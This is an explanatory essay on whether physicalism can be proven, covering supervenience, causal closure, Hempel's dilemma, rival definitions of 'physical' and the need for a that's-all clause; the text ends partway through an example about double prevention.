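# Can physicalism be proven? Its ontological commitment, leaving qualia aside

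## What does physicalism claim, and what would it take to prove it?

Physicalism is the thesis that everything that exists is physical or depends wholly on the physical. Physicalists accept that toothaches, marriages, central banks and football clubs exist, but hold that each is at bottom a physical thing or an arrangement of physical things. Daniel Stoljar's *Physicalism* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the thesis to the claim, traditionally attributed to the Greek philosopher Thales, that everything is water. To judge whether either claim is true, we first need to know what counts as physical (or as water) and what relation everything else must bear to it.

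The view is older than its name. Democritus taught in ancient Greece that there are only atoms and the void, and philosophers have long called such doctrines materialism. Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, members of a group of philosophers and scientists called the Vienna Circle, introduced the word "physicalism" in the 1930s. Commentators often credit them with a thesis about language, that every statement means the same as some statement about physical things. Physicalists today defend a thesis about the world instead, and many writers call it either "physicalism" or "materialism". Some prefer the newer word because physics deals with forces such as gravity, which are not matter in the old sense of inert, extended stuff.

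The main opponents are dualists, who hold that mental things or properties exist in addition to physical ones, and idealists, who hold that reality is fundamentally mental. Physicalism has more adherents among philosophers than its rivals, but not by an overwhelming margin. David Papineau's *Notes to Naturalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites a 2013 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, in which 56.5 percent of respondents accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 27.1 percent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism. In the 2020 survey, the physicalist share was 51.9 percent.

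### What "depends wholly on" means

The word "physical" is hard to define, a problem known as Hempel's dilemma, but examples will do for a start: mass, charge, electrons, rocks and whatever composes them. The other half of the definition needs more explanation. Stoljar's example is the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which has legal power over lower courts, yet no physical object seems to be the court. It is not the building, since the judges could move, and it is not the judges, since they retire. Instead of insisting that everything is a physical object, a physicalist can more plausibly say that the physical facts determine the facts about the court, so that a complete description of the physical world, including everything the bodies of judges, clerks and legislators have ever done, would settle which courts exist and what powers they have.

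Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience, and the standard illustration comes from David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture may be symmetrical or cluttered as a whole, but all there is to it is a dot or the absence of a dot at each point on a grid. Two pictures therefore cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ somewhere in their dots. The dependence runs only one way, because two pictures with different dots can both be symmetrical. In the analogy, the physical features of the universe correspond to the dots, and its mental, biological and social features to the symmetry and clutter.

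Stoljar defines physicalism using possible worlds, which are complete ways a universe could have been. Physicalism is true of a world *w* if and only if every world that duplicates *w* in all physical respects duplicates *w* in all respects. If physicalism is true of the actual world, no possible world matches it particle for particle and yet has different elections, diseases or beliefs.

Identity (the higher-level property is identical to a physical property), realization (a physical property fills the role that defines the higher-level one) and grounding (the higher-level fact holds in virtue of a physical fact) are rival accounts of how the higher level depends on the physical. They attract philosophers mainly because supervenience alone looks too weak to define physicalism. A dualist could hold that mental facts are distinct from physical facts but necessitated by them in every possible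 world, and so accept supervenience while rejecting physicalism. Most philosophers therefore treat supervenience as necessary for physicalism but not sufficient.

### A commitment about what does not exist

Ontology is the study of what exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* defines a theory's ontological commitments as the things or kinds of thing that must exist if the theory is true. A theory that includes the sentence "there are electrons" is committed to electrons, and so is anyone who accepts the theory.

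Most philosophers test a theory's ontological commitments with a method from Quine's *On What There Is* (1948). Quine argued that names are a poor guide because a name can be meaningful without naming anything. He looked instead at words such as "something" and "everything", which logicians represent by variables, and asked what objects those words must range over for the theory's sentences to be true. "Some dogs are white" requires white dogs, but not a further entity, whiteness, that they share. Quine also showed that denying that something exists does not commit us to it. "Pegasus does not exist" means only that no one thing is the winged horse that Bellerophon captured.

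Applied to physicalism, the test gives a curious result. Let P*x* mean "*x* is physical" and D*x* mean "*x* depends wholly on the physical". The thesis is then:

∀*x* (P*x* ∨ D*x*), "everything is physical or depends wholly on the physical",

which is logically equivalent to

¬∃*x* (¬P*x* ∧ ¬D*x*), "there is nothing that is neither".

Both sentences would be true of an empty universe, so neither requires that anything exist. Physicalists believe in electrons, rocks and neurons, but so do most dualists. Physicalists differ in denying that there are souls, vital forces, gods or irreducible mental properties over and above the physical world. They also reject minds as idealists conceive them, since an idealist may accept that there are rocks but holds that rocks depend on minds and not the other way round. Quine's term "ontological commitment" strictly covers only what must exist. Calling physicalism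 an ontological commitment uses the term in a wider sense that also covers what must not exist.

In *Varieties of Causal Closure*, Barbara Montero borrows Leibniz's image of people describing a town from different places. One reports a bakery and a church, another reports wide fields, and all of them can be right as long as nobody adds that there is nothing more to the town. Physicalists make that kind of claim about the world when they say that everything is physical. A single confirmed soul would refute physicalism, but a list of physical things, however long, doesn't amount to physicalism without the further claim that nothing else exists.

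### Causal closure

People often express a materialist outlook by saying that all natural processes have purely material causes. This is a claim about causes, whereas physicalism is a claim about everything. Philosophers call the causal claim the causal closure of the physical, or the completeness of physics. It holds that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, or else physical events fix its chances.

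The words "that has a cause" allow for physical events with no cause, which the big bang may have been. A "sufficient" cause is enough by itself to bring about the effect; without that word, the principle would be compatible with a soul that had to contribute every time a person moved. The part about chances is there for quantum mechanics, because no earlier state of a radioactive atom determines when it will decay, but its physical state does fix the probability. The everyday version, with its "purely", is somewhat stronger, because closure as just stated requires a sufficient physical cause but doesn't rule out a second cause alongside it.

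Suppose a woman raises her arm. Her muscles contract because motor neurons fire, and the motor neurons fire because of earlier activity in her brain. If closure is true, the physical events at each stage are enough to produce the next, or at least to fix its probability. However far back we trace the sequence, we will find no gap that something non-physical must fill.

Physicalism leads to causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause. Ney (2022), in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, points out that this follows if every event is physical and only events can cause events. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim called closure "minimally required of any serious form of physicalism" (quoted in Garcia 2014, *Closing in on Causal Closure*).

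The reverse inference, from closure to physicalism, fails. Closure restricts what can cause physical events but not what physical events can cause. Montero gives the example of invisible fairies that have no effects on anything. If physical processes produced them, closure would still hold but physicalism would be false.

Epiphenomenalism is a serious counterpart to the fairies example. Its defenders hold that physical events cause mental events, but mental events cause nothing physical. In Garcia's example, something in the nervous system produces both the ache of a toothache and the wince, and the ache does not cause the wince. An epiphenomenalist who is a dualist can therefore accept the closure principle and reject physicalism. Kim came close to this position. Ney notes that he accepted closure, held that the felt qualities of experience are not reducible to anything physical, and concluded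 that they have no physical effects. Leibniz had reached a similar position by another route. He thought that the physics of his day left no room for a mind to move matter, so he kept the immaterial mind but denied that it moves matter. In his view, mind and body run in a harmony that God arranged beforehand.

According to Papineau, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), nearly all contemporary views of mind and brain are consistent with closure, including most non-physicalist ones, and few philosophers now argue that the mind makes an independent difference to the physical world. So even overwhelming evidence for closure would not settle the dispute between physicalists and most of their current opponents. To get from closure to physicalism, one needs at least two further premises: that mental events have physical effects, and that those effects do not regularly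 have two separate causes, each sufficient on its own.

### Methodological naturalism

Methodological naturalism is the practice of investigating the world by the methods of science, and in some versions it means looking only for natural causes. Papineau distinguishes two uses of the term. Philosophers of religion use it for the view that natural science requires no particular attitude to religion, so believers and atheists can do it equally well. Other philosophers usually use it for the view that philosophers and scientists share essentially the same enterprise and should use similar methods.

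Neither use implies physicalism. A chemist who believes in God but never cites a miracle in a laboratory report follows the method and rejects the thesis. The linguist Noam Chomsky, as Stoljar recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wants scientists to study consciousness by ordinary scientific methods but regards the philosophical project of establishing or refuting physicalism as misguided. Barbara Forrest, in *Methodological Naturalism and Philosophical Naturalism* (2000), agrees that the method does not logically entail the metaphysics, but argues that the method's record of success makes a naturalistic metaphysics the only reasonable conclusion. That is an argument from evidence and has to be judged as one.

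### The objection from qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. The best-known objection to physicalism is that a person could know every physical fact about colour vision and still not know what seeing red is like. Answering this objection completely would not prove physicalism, because physicalists would still need a reason to think that everything else is physical.

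### Four standards of proof

"Can physicalism be proven?" has different answers depending on what the questioner would accept as proof, and at least four standards are in use.

One standard of proof is deduction from accepted premises. An argument meets it when the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true, and when people have grounds for the premises that do not already include the conclusion. "Everything is physical, therefore minds are physical" is valid, but it would not persuade anyone who doubted that minds are physical. The premises can also be empirical, in which case the conclusion is only as secure as the observations behind them. Ney describes the causal argument, the leading argument for physicalism, as an empirical argument that aims to make physicalism a reasonable position to hold.

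An inductive argument only has to make a general claim more probable, not entail it. For example, many samples of copper that conduct electricity support the claim that all copper does. Montero considers an inductive argument for closure, which is that physiologists have examined living bodies in great detail and found no special mental forces. She grants that this is not conclusive, since such a force might still be discovered, but she thinks that if the positive arguments for mental forces fail, scientific induction should lead people to conclude that there are none. In *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, the philosopher Justin Tiehen assesses the deductive and inductive cases for closure separately. This separation makes sense because the evidence could make closure likely even if physics does not entail it.

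A doctor uses inference to the best explanation when choosing the diagnosis that accounts for all the symptoms with the fewest extra assumptions. Quine thought people should choose an ontology in much the same way. He wrote that accepting an ontology is like accepting a system of physics, and that a reasonable person adopts the simplest conceptual scheme that can put the fragments of experience in order. He also warned that simplicity is not a clear and unambiguous idea, and that competing schemes may each be simple in their own way.

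The most demanding standard of proof is certainty, which excludes every possible doubt. Mathematicians come near it when they derive a theorem from axioms. Physicalism cannot meet it by pure reasoning because, as Papineau observes, stories of immaterial deities who intervene in the world are coherent, so any objection to such causes must come from experience. But the conservation of energy and the germ theory of disease are not certain in this sense either, and neither is dualism. Anyone who faults physicalism only for lacking certainty is objecting to empirical knowledge in general.

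People who argue about physicalism do not always make clear what standard of proof they have in mind. The philosopher Tyler Burge is more careful than most. In 1993 he wrote, in a line Papineau quotes, "Materialism is not established, or even deeply supported, by science". These are two separate claims, and a reader could accept the first while thinking that science supports materialism rather well.

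## Can "physical" be defined so that the claim is neither false nor empty?

Rocks, mass and electrons are physical, but a list of examples does not settle new cases. If physicists discovered a field unlike any they know now, or someone confirmed that ghosts exist, we would need a general definition of "physical" to say whether the discovery refuted physicalism. The natural definition is that physical things are the ones physicists' theories describe, but the philosopher of science Carl Hempel showed why this is hard to make precise.

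### Hempel's dilemma

Hempel raised the problem in 1980, in comments on a book by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He was criticizing Neurath's physicalism, which he read as the claim that the language of physics can serve as the single language of all science. "The language of what physics is meant?" he asked. It could not be eighteenth-century physics, whose vocabulary included "caloric fluid", a substance that people then took heat to be. It could not be today's physics either, since that will also change. Physicalists seemed to need a language fit for a true theory of all physical phenomena, and Hempel thought it quite unclear what a "physical phenomenon" was.

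Hempel wanted to know whose vocabulary physicalists had in mind, not which things in the world are physical. In 1990, Tim Crane and Hugh Mellor applied the argument to the claim that everything is physical, and added the option of future physics, which Hempel had not discussed. Andrew Melnyk stated a similar version in 1997 in order to answer it. In both versions, the difficulty is how to use a theory of physics to say what exists if everything is physical.

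Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, sets out this version as a clash between four statements, each attractive by itself:

1. Everything that exists is either physical or ultimately depends on the physical.
2. To fix what "physical" means in that claim, we have to choose a theory or theories of physics.
3. Today's theories of physics very likely do not describe everything there is.
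4. Nobody yet knows what future theories of physics will contain.

Gyenis assumes that physicalists want their claim to be true, to have a definite meaning and not to be a tautology. They cannot meet all three conditions and also keep all four statements.

If a physicalist defines "physical" by today's physics, physicalism is very likely false. Stoljar explains why in *Hempel's Dilemma*. Suppose later physicists discover a basic property, F, that is missing from today's list of physical properties. The beauty of Venice isn't on the list either, but a physicalist can say that properties on the list necessitate it. Nothing on the list necessitates F, so F is neither physical by this definition nor dependent on the physical, and one such property makes physicalism false.

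If the physicalist defines "physical" by future physics, nobody can now say what the claim means. It may also come true in a way that no physicalist intended, because future physicists might count minds among the basic things. In *There IS a Question of Physicalism*, Dahan treats this as the main danger, because if physics became complete by taking in irreducible mental entities, nobody could tell physicalism from dualism. If the physicalist instead appeals to an ideal physics, which covers everything by definition, the claim is true but empty, and dualists can accept it too.

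Most replies reject one of the four statements, but some philosophers say that physicalism is an attitude towards physics and so not a statement.

### Accepting today's physics

J. J. C. Smart argued in 1978 that revolutions in the unfinished parts of physics will teach us nothing important about the mind-body problem. If the mind is the brain, and the brain is essentially a network of nerve cells, then the relevant physics is that of ordinary matter, which physicists already understand well. David Lewis in 1994 and Peter Bokulich in 2011 gave similar replies.

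Firt, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) object in *Hempel's Dilemma* that confident forecasts of this sort have a bad record. The physicist Albert Michelson wrote in 1903 that the chance of new discoveries supplanting the fundamental laws was "exceedingly remote", and came to regret it. In 1980 Stephen Hawking thought that physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century, but by 2002 he had changed his mind. Physicists also disagree about which of today's problems are deep, so it is hard to know which parts of physics are safe from revision. In some approaches to quantum gravity, even spacetime is not fundamental.

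Firt and colleagues also claim that John von Neumann's standard 1932 formulation of quantum mechanics cannot do without the observer's mental state. Gyenis replies that von Neumann's book never uses the words "mind", "mental" or "consciousness", and that physicists have versions of the theory, such as Bohmian mechanics, that make the same predictions and give observers no special role. Gyenis seems to have the stronger argument. But even if Smart is right, his reply shows only that minds are physical, given that minds are brains. It does not show that everything is physical, because whatever physicists next find outside ordinary matter would still be missing from today's list.

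Melnyk grants that today's physics is probably false and incomplete, and that physicalism defined by it is therefore probably false too, but he denies that physicalists should give it up for that reason. In *How to keep the 'physical' in physicalism* (1997), he argues that accepting a hypothesis does not require thinking it probable, only thinking it more probable than its relevant rivals. Wilson's *On Characterizing the Physical* (2005) quotes his definition of a relevant rival. The rival must aim at a significant number of the same theoretical goals, and neither hypothesis may supervene on the other. Someone must also have actually formulated the rival, so a future theory that nobody has thought of yet does not count.

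Suppose a philosopher gives physicalism, as defined by today's physics, a probability of 10 percent, dualism 3 percent, idealism 2 percent, and theories that nobody has yet proposed 85 percent. By Melnyk's standard, this philosopher accepts physicalism. David Pineda, writing in 2006 about defining physicalism by current physics, called it "absurd to believe in a thesis we know will most likely be false". Melnyk can answer that scientific realists treat their best current theories the same way. But he has changed what it takes to be a physicalist, and a physicalist who concedes that the claim is probably false can hardly hope to prove it.

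### Impetus

Another objection applies to any definition based on one particular theory, however good the theory is. The medieval philosopher Jean Buridan held that someone who throws a stone gives it impetus, a power that keeps it moving until air resistance and the stone's weight use it up. Impetus doesn't exist, but if it had, it would have been a physical property, and physicalism could have been true in a world that worked as Buridan thought.

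Stoljar uses this example to show that being physical is different from appearing in a true theory. Unlike the truth of a theory, whether a property is physical does not depend on how the world happens to be. Today's physics leaves out impetus, and so would the true physics at the end of inquiry, because a true theory includes only properties that things actually have. Definitions based on either would wrongly class impetus as non-physical. Whichever theory we choose, another possible physical theory could include properties missing from it.

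Defining "physical" by every theory that anyone ever formulates doesn't help. Stoljar imagines that Neanderthals outlived modern humans and never developed science. Nobody would then have formulated a theory of mass, but mass would still have been physical.

Stoljar concludes that the dilemma rests on a false choice between today's physics and tomorrow's. He thinks we should define "physical" by appeal to a kind of theory, the physical kind, which includes Buridan's, Newton's and today's theories. He admits that it is very hard to say what makes a theory one of this kind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he considers the idea that such theories share a family resemblance, meaning overlapping similarities with no single feature common to all. That would free physicalists from the choice, but we still couldn't say whether a well-confirmed theory of ghosts would be a physical theory.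 Until we can, it is unclear what would refute physicalism.

### Starting from rocks and planets

We might instead define the physical by reference to objects rather than theories. On what Stoljar calls the object-based conception, a property is physical if it is the sort of property that paradigm physical objects, such as rocks and planets, and their constituents have. Solidity, location and mass therefore count as physical.

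According to Wilson, the most common objection to such definitions is that they count too much as physical. Panpsychists hold that mentality is everywhere, and on an extreme version of their view, rocks and planets are conscious just as we are. If that were true, consciousness would be a property of paradigm physical objects and would therefore count as physical. Physicalism would then be true in a world that most physicalists would take to refute it.

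Stoljar replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that every definition by example has this weakness. If we explain "red" as the colour of things like blood, we assume that blood is red. But a person could wrongly believe that blood is green and still understand the word "red". The weakness therefore doesn't make "physical" meaningless any more than it makes "red" meaningless.

This is a fair defence of the word, but it helps less in proving physicalism. Barbara Montero pointed out in 1999 that rocks are central examples of the physical only if we assume that idealism is false. If rocks were made of sensations, as some idealists believe, things like rocks would be mental. A physicalist who starts from rocks has already assumed something that idealists deny.

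There is also a historical reason for caution. Crane and Mellor noted that seventeenth-century materialists defined matter as solid, inert, impenetrable and conserved, and as interacting only on contact. Physicists later found this definition wrong in almost every respect. Modern physicalists let physicists decide what there is because their predecessors tried to decide it in advance and failed.

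### Defining the physical as what is not mental

Montero and David Papineau suggest defining the physical by what it is not, an approach philosophers call the *via negativa*, or negative way. On the simplest version, a property is physical if and only if it is not mental. Most people who argue about physicalism are arguing about minds, so they may not need to know what a finished physics will contain, as long as they know it won't contain minds.

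Vital force is a counterexample to defining "physical" as "non-mental". Vitalists believed that a special force, the *élan vital*, distinguishes living things from dead ones. They were wrong, but their view was not contradictory. In a world where they were right, moss would have vital force without having a mind, so vital force would be non-mental and therefore physical under this definition. Biologists could then discover a force found only in living things, over and above everything in physics, and the discovery would not refute physicalism. But physicalists deny that such forces exist.

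We could weaken the definition to say only that nothing mental is physical, without adding that everything else is. But some physicalists hold that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, which would make it both mental and physical. This definition would rule out their view, and a definition of a word shouldn't be able to show that they are mistaken.

Wilson's version avoids the problem about pain. She counts something as physical if and only if physicists describe it, at least approximately accurately, in today's physics or in ideal future physics, and it is not *fundamentally* mental. The firing of nerve fibres can be physical even if it is also pain, because it is a complex process and not a basic ingredient of the world.

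Wilson also thinks critics misplace the worry about future physics. We already know that it will be a scientific theory describing things that are, for practical purposes, fundamental. Defining "physical" by that theory would not make physicalism trivially true, because it would still be a real question whether everything else is nothing over and above those things. She worries instead that future physicists might introduce conscious particles or basic mental forces. Physicalists who had promised to call physical whatever physicists describe would then have to count these as physical. They can avoid this by requiring that nothing physical be fundamentally mental.

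The case of vital force is now less damaging, because vital force would count as physical only if physicists came to include it in their theories. Some physicalists might still be uncomfortable that Wilson's definition would count it as physical then. Stoljar objects instead that the definition rules out a world whose fundamental properties are both mental and physical. Such a world is far-fetched but seems possible, and the definition makes it impossible merely by the meaning of the word "physical".

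Wilson now defends the requirement by pointing to what people use the concept "physical" for, which is to frame the mind-body problem and to separate physicalism from rivals such as panpsychism. She no longer claims that the requirement is simply part of what the word means. Her definition is therefore partly a decision about usage. The definition helps anyone who wants to test physicalism, because we know that evidence of fundamental mentality would count against physicalism.

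### Defining the physical by its vocabulary

Physicists have changed their minds about caloric, matter and space, but structuralists think physicists still use the same kind of language. In the strict version of this view that Bertrand Russell suggested in 1927, physical theories contain only logical and mathematical terms. Recent structuralists also allow terms for causes and laws. Physicalism then becomes the claim that everything depends on properties this restricted vocabulary can express. Future discoveries would not undermine the definition, because physicists would state them in the same vocabulary.

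Stoljar objects that physicists tell us much more than this. They tell us about mass, energy, electrons and protons, and it is hard to see how the vocabulary of mathematics, causes and laws alone could capture all of that. He thinks structuralism gets some of its appeal from scientists' use of mathematical models. A model of a planet's orbit may consist only of equations, but physicalism is a claim about the planet itself, which is more than equations.

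The vocabulary may also be too broad. Words such as "cause" and "law" are not specific to any subject, so they could also describe the behaviour of souls, if souls existed and behaved in a lawlike way. A structuralist would need some further reason to call souls non-physical.

### Comparing what theories can tell apart

Gyenis cites a 2020 survey by Gregor Hörzer, who concluded that every prominent account of the physical fails at least one reasonable test. Gyenis therefore leaves "physical" undefined. He keeps the statements about choosing a theory, about today's physics and about future physics, and replaces the first statement, physicalism itself, with a claim about how theories relate to one another. He calls it *empirical structure physicalism*.

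He begins with a region of space and time, such as one room for five minutes. Every theory supplies a stock of possible descriptions of what might happen in a region. Some of them fit what observers measure there, within the margin of error that the theory allows. The descriptions that fit are the region's *empirical content* according to the theory. If *T* is the theory and *R* the region, we can write this as

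*e*<sub>T</sub>(*R*) = the set of descriptions in *T* that fit *R*.

Next, we group together regions that have the same empirical content. This partitions the regions into non-overlapping groups. Gyenis calls this partition the theory's *empirical structure*. It shows which regions the theory distinguishes.

Suppose there are four cups of tea on a table. Cups A and B are at 80 degrees Celsius, C is at 70 and D is at 20. One simple theory describes tea only as "hot" or "not hot", and another gives the temperature in degrees. They sort the cups as follows:

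- Hot or not: {A, B, C}, {D}
- Temperature: {A, B}, {C}, {D}

Every group in the temperature partition lies wholly inside one group of the hot-or-not partition. The temperature partition therefore *refines* the other one, and whenever the simpler theory can tell two cups apart, the temperature theory can too. In Gyenis's terms, the simpler theory *supervenes* on the temperature theory. In symbols, *T* supervenes on *T*′ if and only if, for all regions *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>,

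if *e*<sub>T</sub>(*R*<sub>1</sub>) ≠ *e*<sub>T</sub>(*R*<sub>2</sub>), then *e*<sub>T′</sub>(*R*<sub>1</sub>) ≠ *e*<sub>T′</sub>(*R*<sub>2</sub>).

Now suppose that A and C contain sugar, and B and D do not. A theory of sweetness sorts the cups into {A, C} and {B, D}. It distinguishes A from B, which the temperature theory cannot do, so it does not supervene on the temperature theory. If we add a theory of chemical composition to the temperature theory, the two together can distinguish A from B. Gyenis allows this because he requires only that at least one theory in a collection register each difference.

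Empirical structure physicalism is the claim that all of today's other sciences, including psychology, supervene in this sense on both today's and tomorrow's physics. So whenever psychologists can tell two situations apart, physicists can too. To make this plausible, Gyenis imagines two people in separate rooms who hear the same question over a loudspeaker. If one answers "yes" and the other "no", their voices move the air differently, and physicists could detect the difference. Gyenis maintains that the same holds for every method of measurement in today's sciences.

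The incompleteness of today's physics does no damage here. The claim doesn't require physicists to have a full list of what exists, only that their theories register a difference wherever other theories do. For future physics, Gyenis relies on the history of the subject. Einstein's general relativity can draw every distinction that Newton's theory of gravity draws successfully, and it also works over very long periods, where Newton's theory fails. (The orbit of Mercury departs from Newtonian predictions by 43 arcseconds a century, and over a million years the error becomes too large to ignore.)

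Gyenis expects physicists to keep their ability to tell situations apart, since they would hardly discard a theory they needed for doing so. If psychology supervenes on today's physics, and today's physics supervenes on tomorrow's, then psychology supervenes on tomorrow's physics. He calls this an optimistic meta-induction, unlike the better-known pessimistic one, which concludes from the failure of past theories that today's are probably false too. Both could be right, because caloric and epicycles can disappear from physics while the ability to tell the relevant situations apart survives. Gyenis illustrates the historical premise but doesn't defend it at length. One objection is that new theories sometimes lose successes that their predecessors had. He answers that the supposed cases he knows of involve lost explanations, not lost predictions, or equations that physicists never discarded.

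Gyenis gives up physicalism as a claim about what exists. He says that his thesis is not metaphysical and that he has not tried to define "physical". A dualist can accept the thesis. Suppose that two rooms are physically the same but only one contains a soul. If no scientific theory can detect the soul, then no theory distinguishes the rooms, and empirical structure physicalism is still true. Gyenis replies with a principle he calls Occam's Contrastive Razor, according to which we should have little confidence in a difference between two regions that no current empirical theory successfully registers. But then the case against the soul depends on this principle, which a dualist may reject.

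His example of the two rooms also suggests that the thesis is easy to satisfy. Psychologists learn about minds through speech, behaviour and instruments, which would all involve physical events whether or not minds were physical.

### Does the dilemma also apply to dualism?

Firt and colleagues think that physicalists' trouble defining "physical" should not reassure dualists. They argue that the same dilemma arises for any theory that explains what we observe by some deeper structure and that can change. The theory that heat is the motion of molecules, for example, meets the first condition. A dualist theory meets both if it includes any substantial account of what minds are.

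Firt and colleagues consider three options for dualists. If dualists define the mental as whatever is not physical, they need to know what "physical" means, so they have the same problem as physicalists. They can avoid the dilemma by saying nothing about the nature of minds, but Firt and colleagues find such a theory too poor to be worth examining. The third option is to offer a theory of souls or mental substances. Current theories of that kind add no predictions of their own and are probably partial or false, and nobody knows what their successors will be like. Firt and colleagues conclude that the dilemma is a general sceptical argument against theories of hidden structure that may change. If it is a good argument, it gives no reason to prefer dualism to physicalism.

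In *Two construals of Hempel's dilemma*, Buzaglo (2024) disagrees. He thinks that there are two reasons to expect today's physics to be false, and that dualists can largely cope with both.

One reason to think today's physics is probably false is that past theories turned out to be false. Buzaglo points out that scientists have discarded hidden things such as caloric, but not the everyday things they wanted to explain, such as boiling water. He argues that pains and beliefs are more like boiling water than like quarks. We explain people's behaviour by saying, for example, that a woman opened the door because she believed someone was outside, and such explanations have hardly changed in thousands of years. A dualist can use them to say what "mental" means. Physicalists have no equally good option, because relying on an everyday notion of the physical would cut their thesis off from physics.

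The other reason is that today's physics has particular unsolved problems. Buzaglo thinks that if this is the only reason for doubt, future physics will probably be recognisable to us and will perhaps still include electrons and magnetic fields. The remaining danger is that it might also include minds. That would be bad for physicalists, who want to explain minds by something else, but Buzaglo thinks it would not trouble dualists, who never wanted to keep minds out.

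Buzaglo concedes that dualists who believe in souls, or who propose hidden mechanisms for consciousness, are vulnerable to the historical argument, and that critics can fairly complain that the dualism he defends explains little. His point about everyday psychology is still a good one. Firt and colleagues argue that we cannot use pain as a clear example of the mental without assuming that it isn't physical. Buzaglo replies that a clear example of the mental could also turn out to be physical, just as the enzyme alkaline phosphatase is plainly biological and presumably physical too.

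He is less convincing when he says that a physics that includes minds would not threaten dualists. Dualists say that minds are not physical. If "physical" means whatever is on the final list of physics, and minds are on that list, then the dualists' claim is false. They can avoid this by saying only that something mental is fundamental, which a physicalist who follows Wilson can deny. The two sides would then clearly disagree without having to predict the future of physics.

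### Why a proof needs a definition

Firt and colleagues compare "heat is caloric" with "heat is physical". The first statement is false but clear, and scientists were able to reject it because the theory of caloric specified what caloric was supposed to be and how it was supposed to behave. We don't know what would make the second statement false until we know what "physical" means, and the same problem applies to "everything is physical".

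Physicalism can't be proven or refuted until it is stated as a definite claim. The claim that everything depends on the entities in today's physics is definite enough to test, but few people expect it to survive. The claim that everything depends on whatever an ideal theory of everything would list is easy to prove, but the proof is worthless. The claim that nothing is fundamentally mental is definite enough for evidence to bear on it, and we could argue for it without knowing what the final physics will be. But establishing it would not rule out vital forces.

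## Can any set of facts prove that nothing else exists?

Even if we settled on a workable definition of "physical" and physicists then correctly listed every physical fact, physicalism wouldn't follow from their list. The reason applies to any claim about everything and isn't specific to minds.

Imagine a room with a desk, a lamp and a chair in it. The sentences "there is a desk", "there is a lamp" and "there is a chair" are all true, but they would also be true if a cat were asleep behind the desk, so they do not entail that there is no cat. The same holds for a list of any length. If *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub> are all the things there are, and P*x* means "*x* is physical", then

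P*a*<sub>1</sub> ∧ P*a*<sub>2</sub> ∧ … ∧ P*a*<sub>n</sub>

does not entail ∀*x* P*x*, "everything is physical". The inference is valid only if we add

∀*x* (*x* = *a*<sub>1</sub> ∨ … ∨ *x* = *a*<sub>n</sub>), "there is nothing besides these *n* things".

But this is a claim that nothing else exists, the sort of claim we were trying to prove. Adding more sentences like "there is a lamp" won't prove it, since they only make the list longer. In the room we can check by looking behind the desk, because the room has walls and cats are visible. But nobody can search the whole universe, and people who believe in non-physical things often hold that no instrument could detect these things.

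### The that's-all clause

The same problem affects the supervenience definition from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by which physicalism is true only if every physical duplicate of our world duplicates it in all respects. Physicalists deny that ghosts exist, but they need not think ghosts are impossible. *A note on the definition of physicalism* explains that if there could be a world physically identical to ours but with ghosts added, then our world has a physical duplicate that differs from it, and physicalism is false by this definition even if no ghost has ever existed here.

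The philosopher Frank Jackson repaired the definition in 1998 by comparing our world only with its *minimal* physical duplicates, which match it in every physical respect and contain nothing more than that requires. The ghost world contains something more, so it no longer counts against physicalism.

Jackson and David Chalmers also put the idea in terms of truths. Let P be all the physical truths together, and let T be a "that's-all" truth, that the world contains nothing beyond what it must contain for P to be true. Physicalism then requires that P and T together entail every truth. (They may also need truths such as "today is Tuesday", which depend on the speaker's place in the world.)

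T only rules things out, and there is a simple argument that it is not a physical fact. If physicalism is true, our world and the ghost world share every physical truth, but T is true only in ours. So the physical truths do not settle whether T is true. Physicalists can fairly reply that T is not an extra ingredient of the world, only the statement that there are none. Anyone who offers a complete account of the world needs a similar statement. A dualist who lists all the bodies and souls, for example, must still add that there are no vital forces.

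The need for T is therefore no reason to prefer dualism, but T cannot be used to prove physicalism, because it is very nearly physicalism itself. If the world contains nothing beyond what the physical truths require, then everything is physical or necessitated by the physical. Dualists will reject T for the same reasons they reject physicalism.

Jackson's wording also has a loophole. "Every minimal physical duplicate of our world is a full duplicate" is true if there are no minimal physical duplicates, just as "every unicorn in this field is white" is true of a field without unicorns. Suppose the physical facts required a ghost to exist but left open whether it was kind or cruel. Any physical duplicate of our world would then contain a kind ghost or a cruel one, though the physical facts did not require that particular sort. None would be minimal, so the definition would count physicalism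 as true even though our world contained a ghost. *A note on the definition of physicalism*, which uses a reversal of colour experiences as its example, proposes adding that at least one minimal physical duplicate exists.

Philosophers disagree about a harder case, that of a "blocker", such as an angel whose spell stops anyone from feeling pain but leaves every physical fact unchanged. Stephan Leuenberger argued in 2008 that physicalists can accept that a world with a blocker is possible. John Hawthorne and Daniel Stoljar argued that physicalists cannot, which seems right. If a blocker is possible, the physical facts guarantee pain only when nothing interferes, so pain does not depend on those facts alone.

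### An escort for a billiard ball

In *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, Tiehen argues that the physical truths do not entail causal closure either, although closure might look easier to prove than physicalism because it concerns only the causes of physical events.

He starts with a standard example from the literature on causation. Bomber is on the way to destroy Target. Enemy is about to shoot Bomber down, but Bomber's escort, Fighter, shoots Enemy down first, and Bomber destroys Target. Philosophers call this double prevention, because Fighter prevented something that would have prevented the bombing. If Fighter had not acted, Target would have survived, so it is natural to count Fighter's action as a cause of the destruction. Yet Fighter never fired at Target and passed no energy to it.

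Next, Tiehen takes an ordinary billiard shot in our world, in which the cue ball knocks the 8-ball into the corner pocket. He then imagines a world *w* that contains a non-physical substance, "ectoplasm", which stops the 8-ball dead when the cue ball strikes it. This world differs from ours in its physical facts, because the 8-ball never reaches the pocket, and in its physical laws, because energy disappears.

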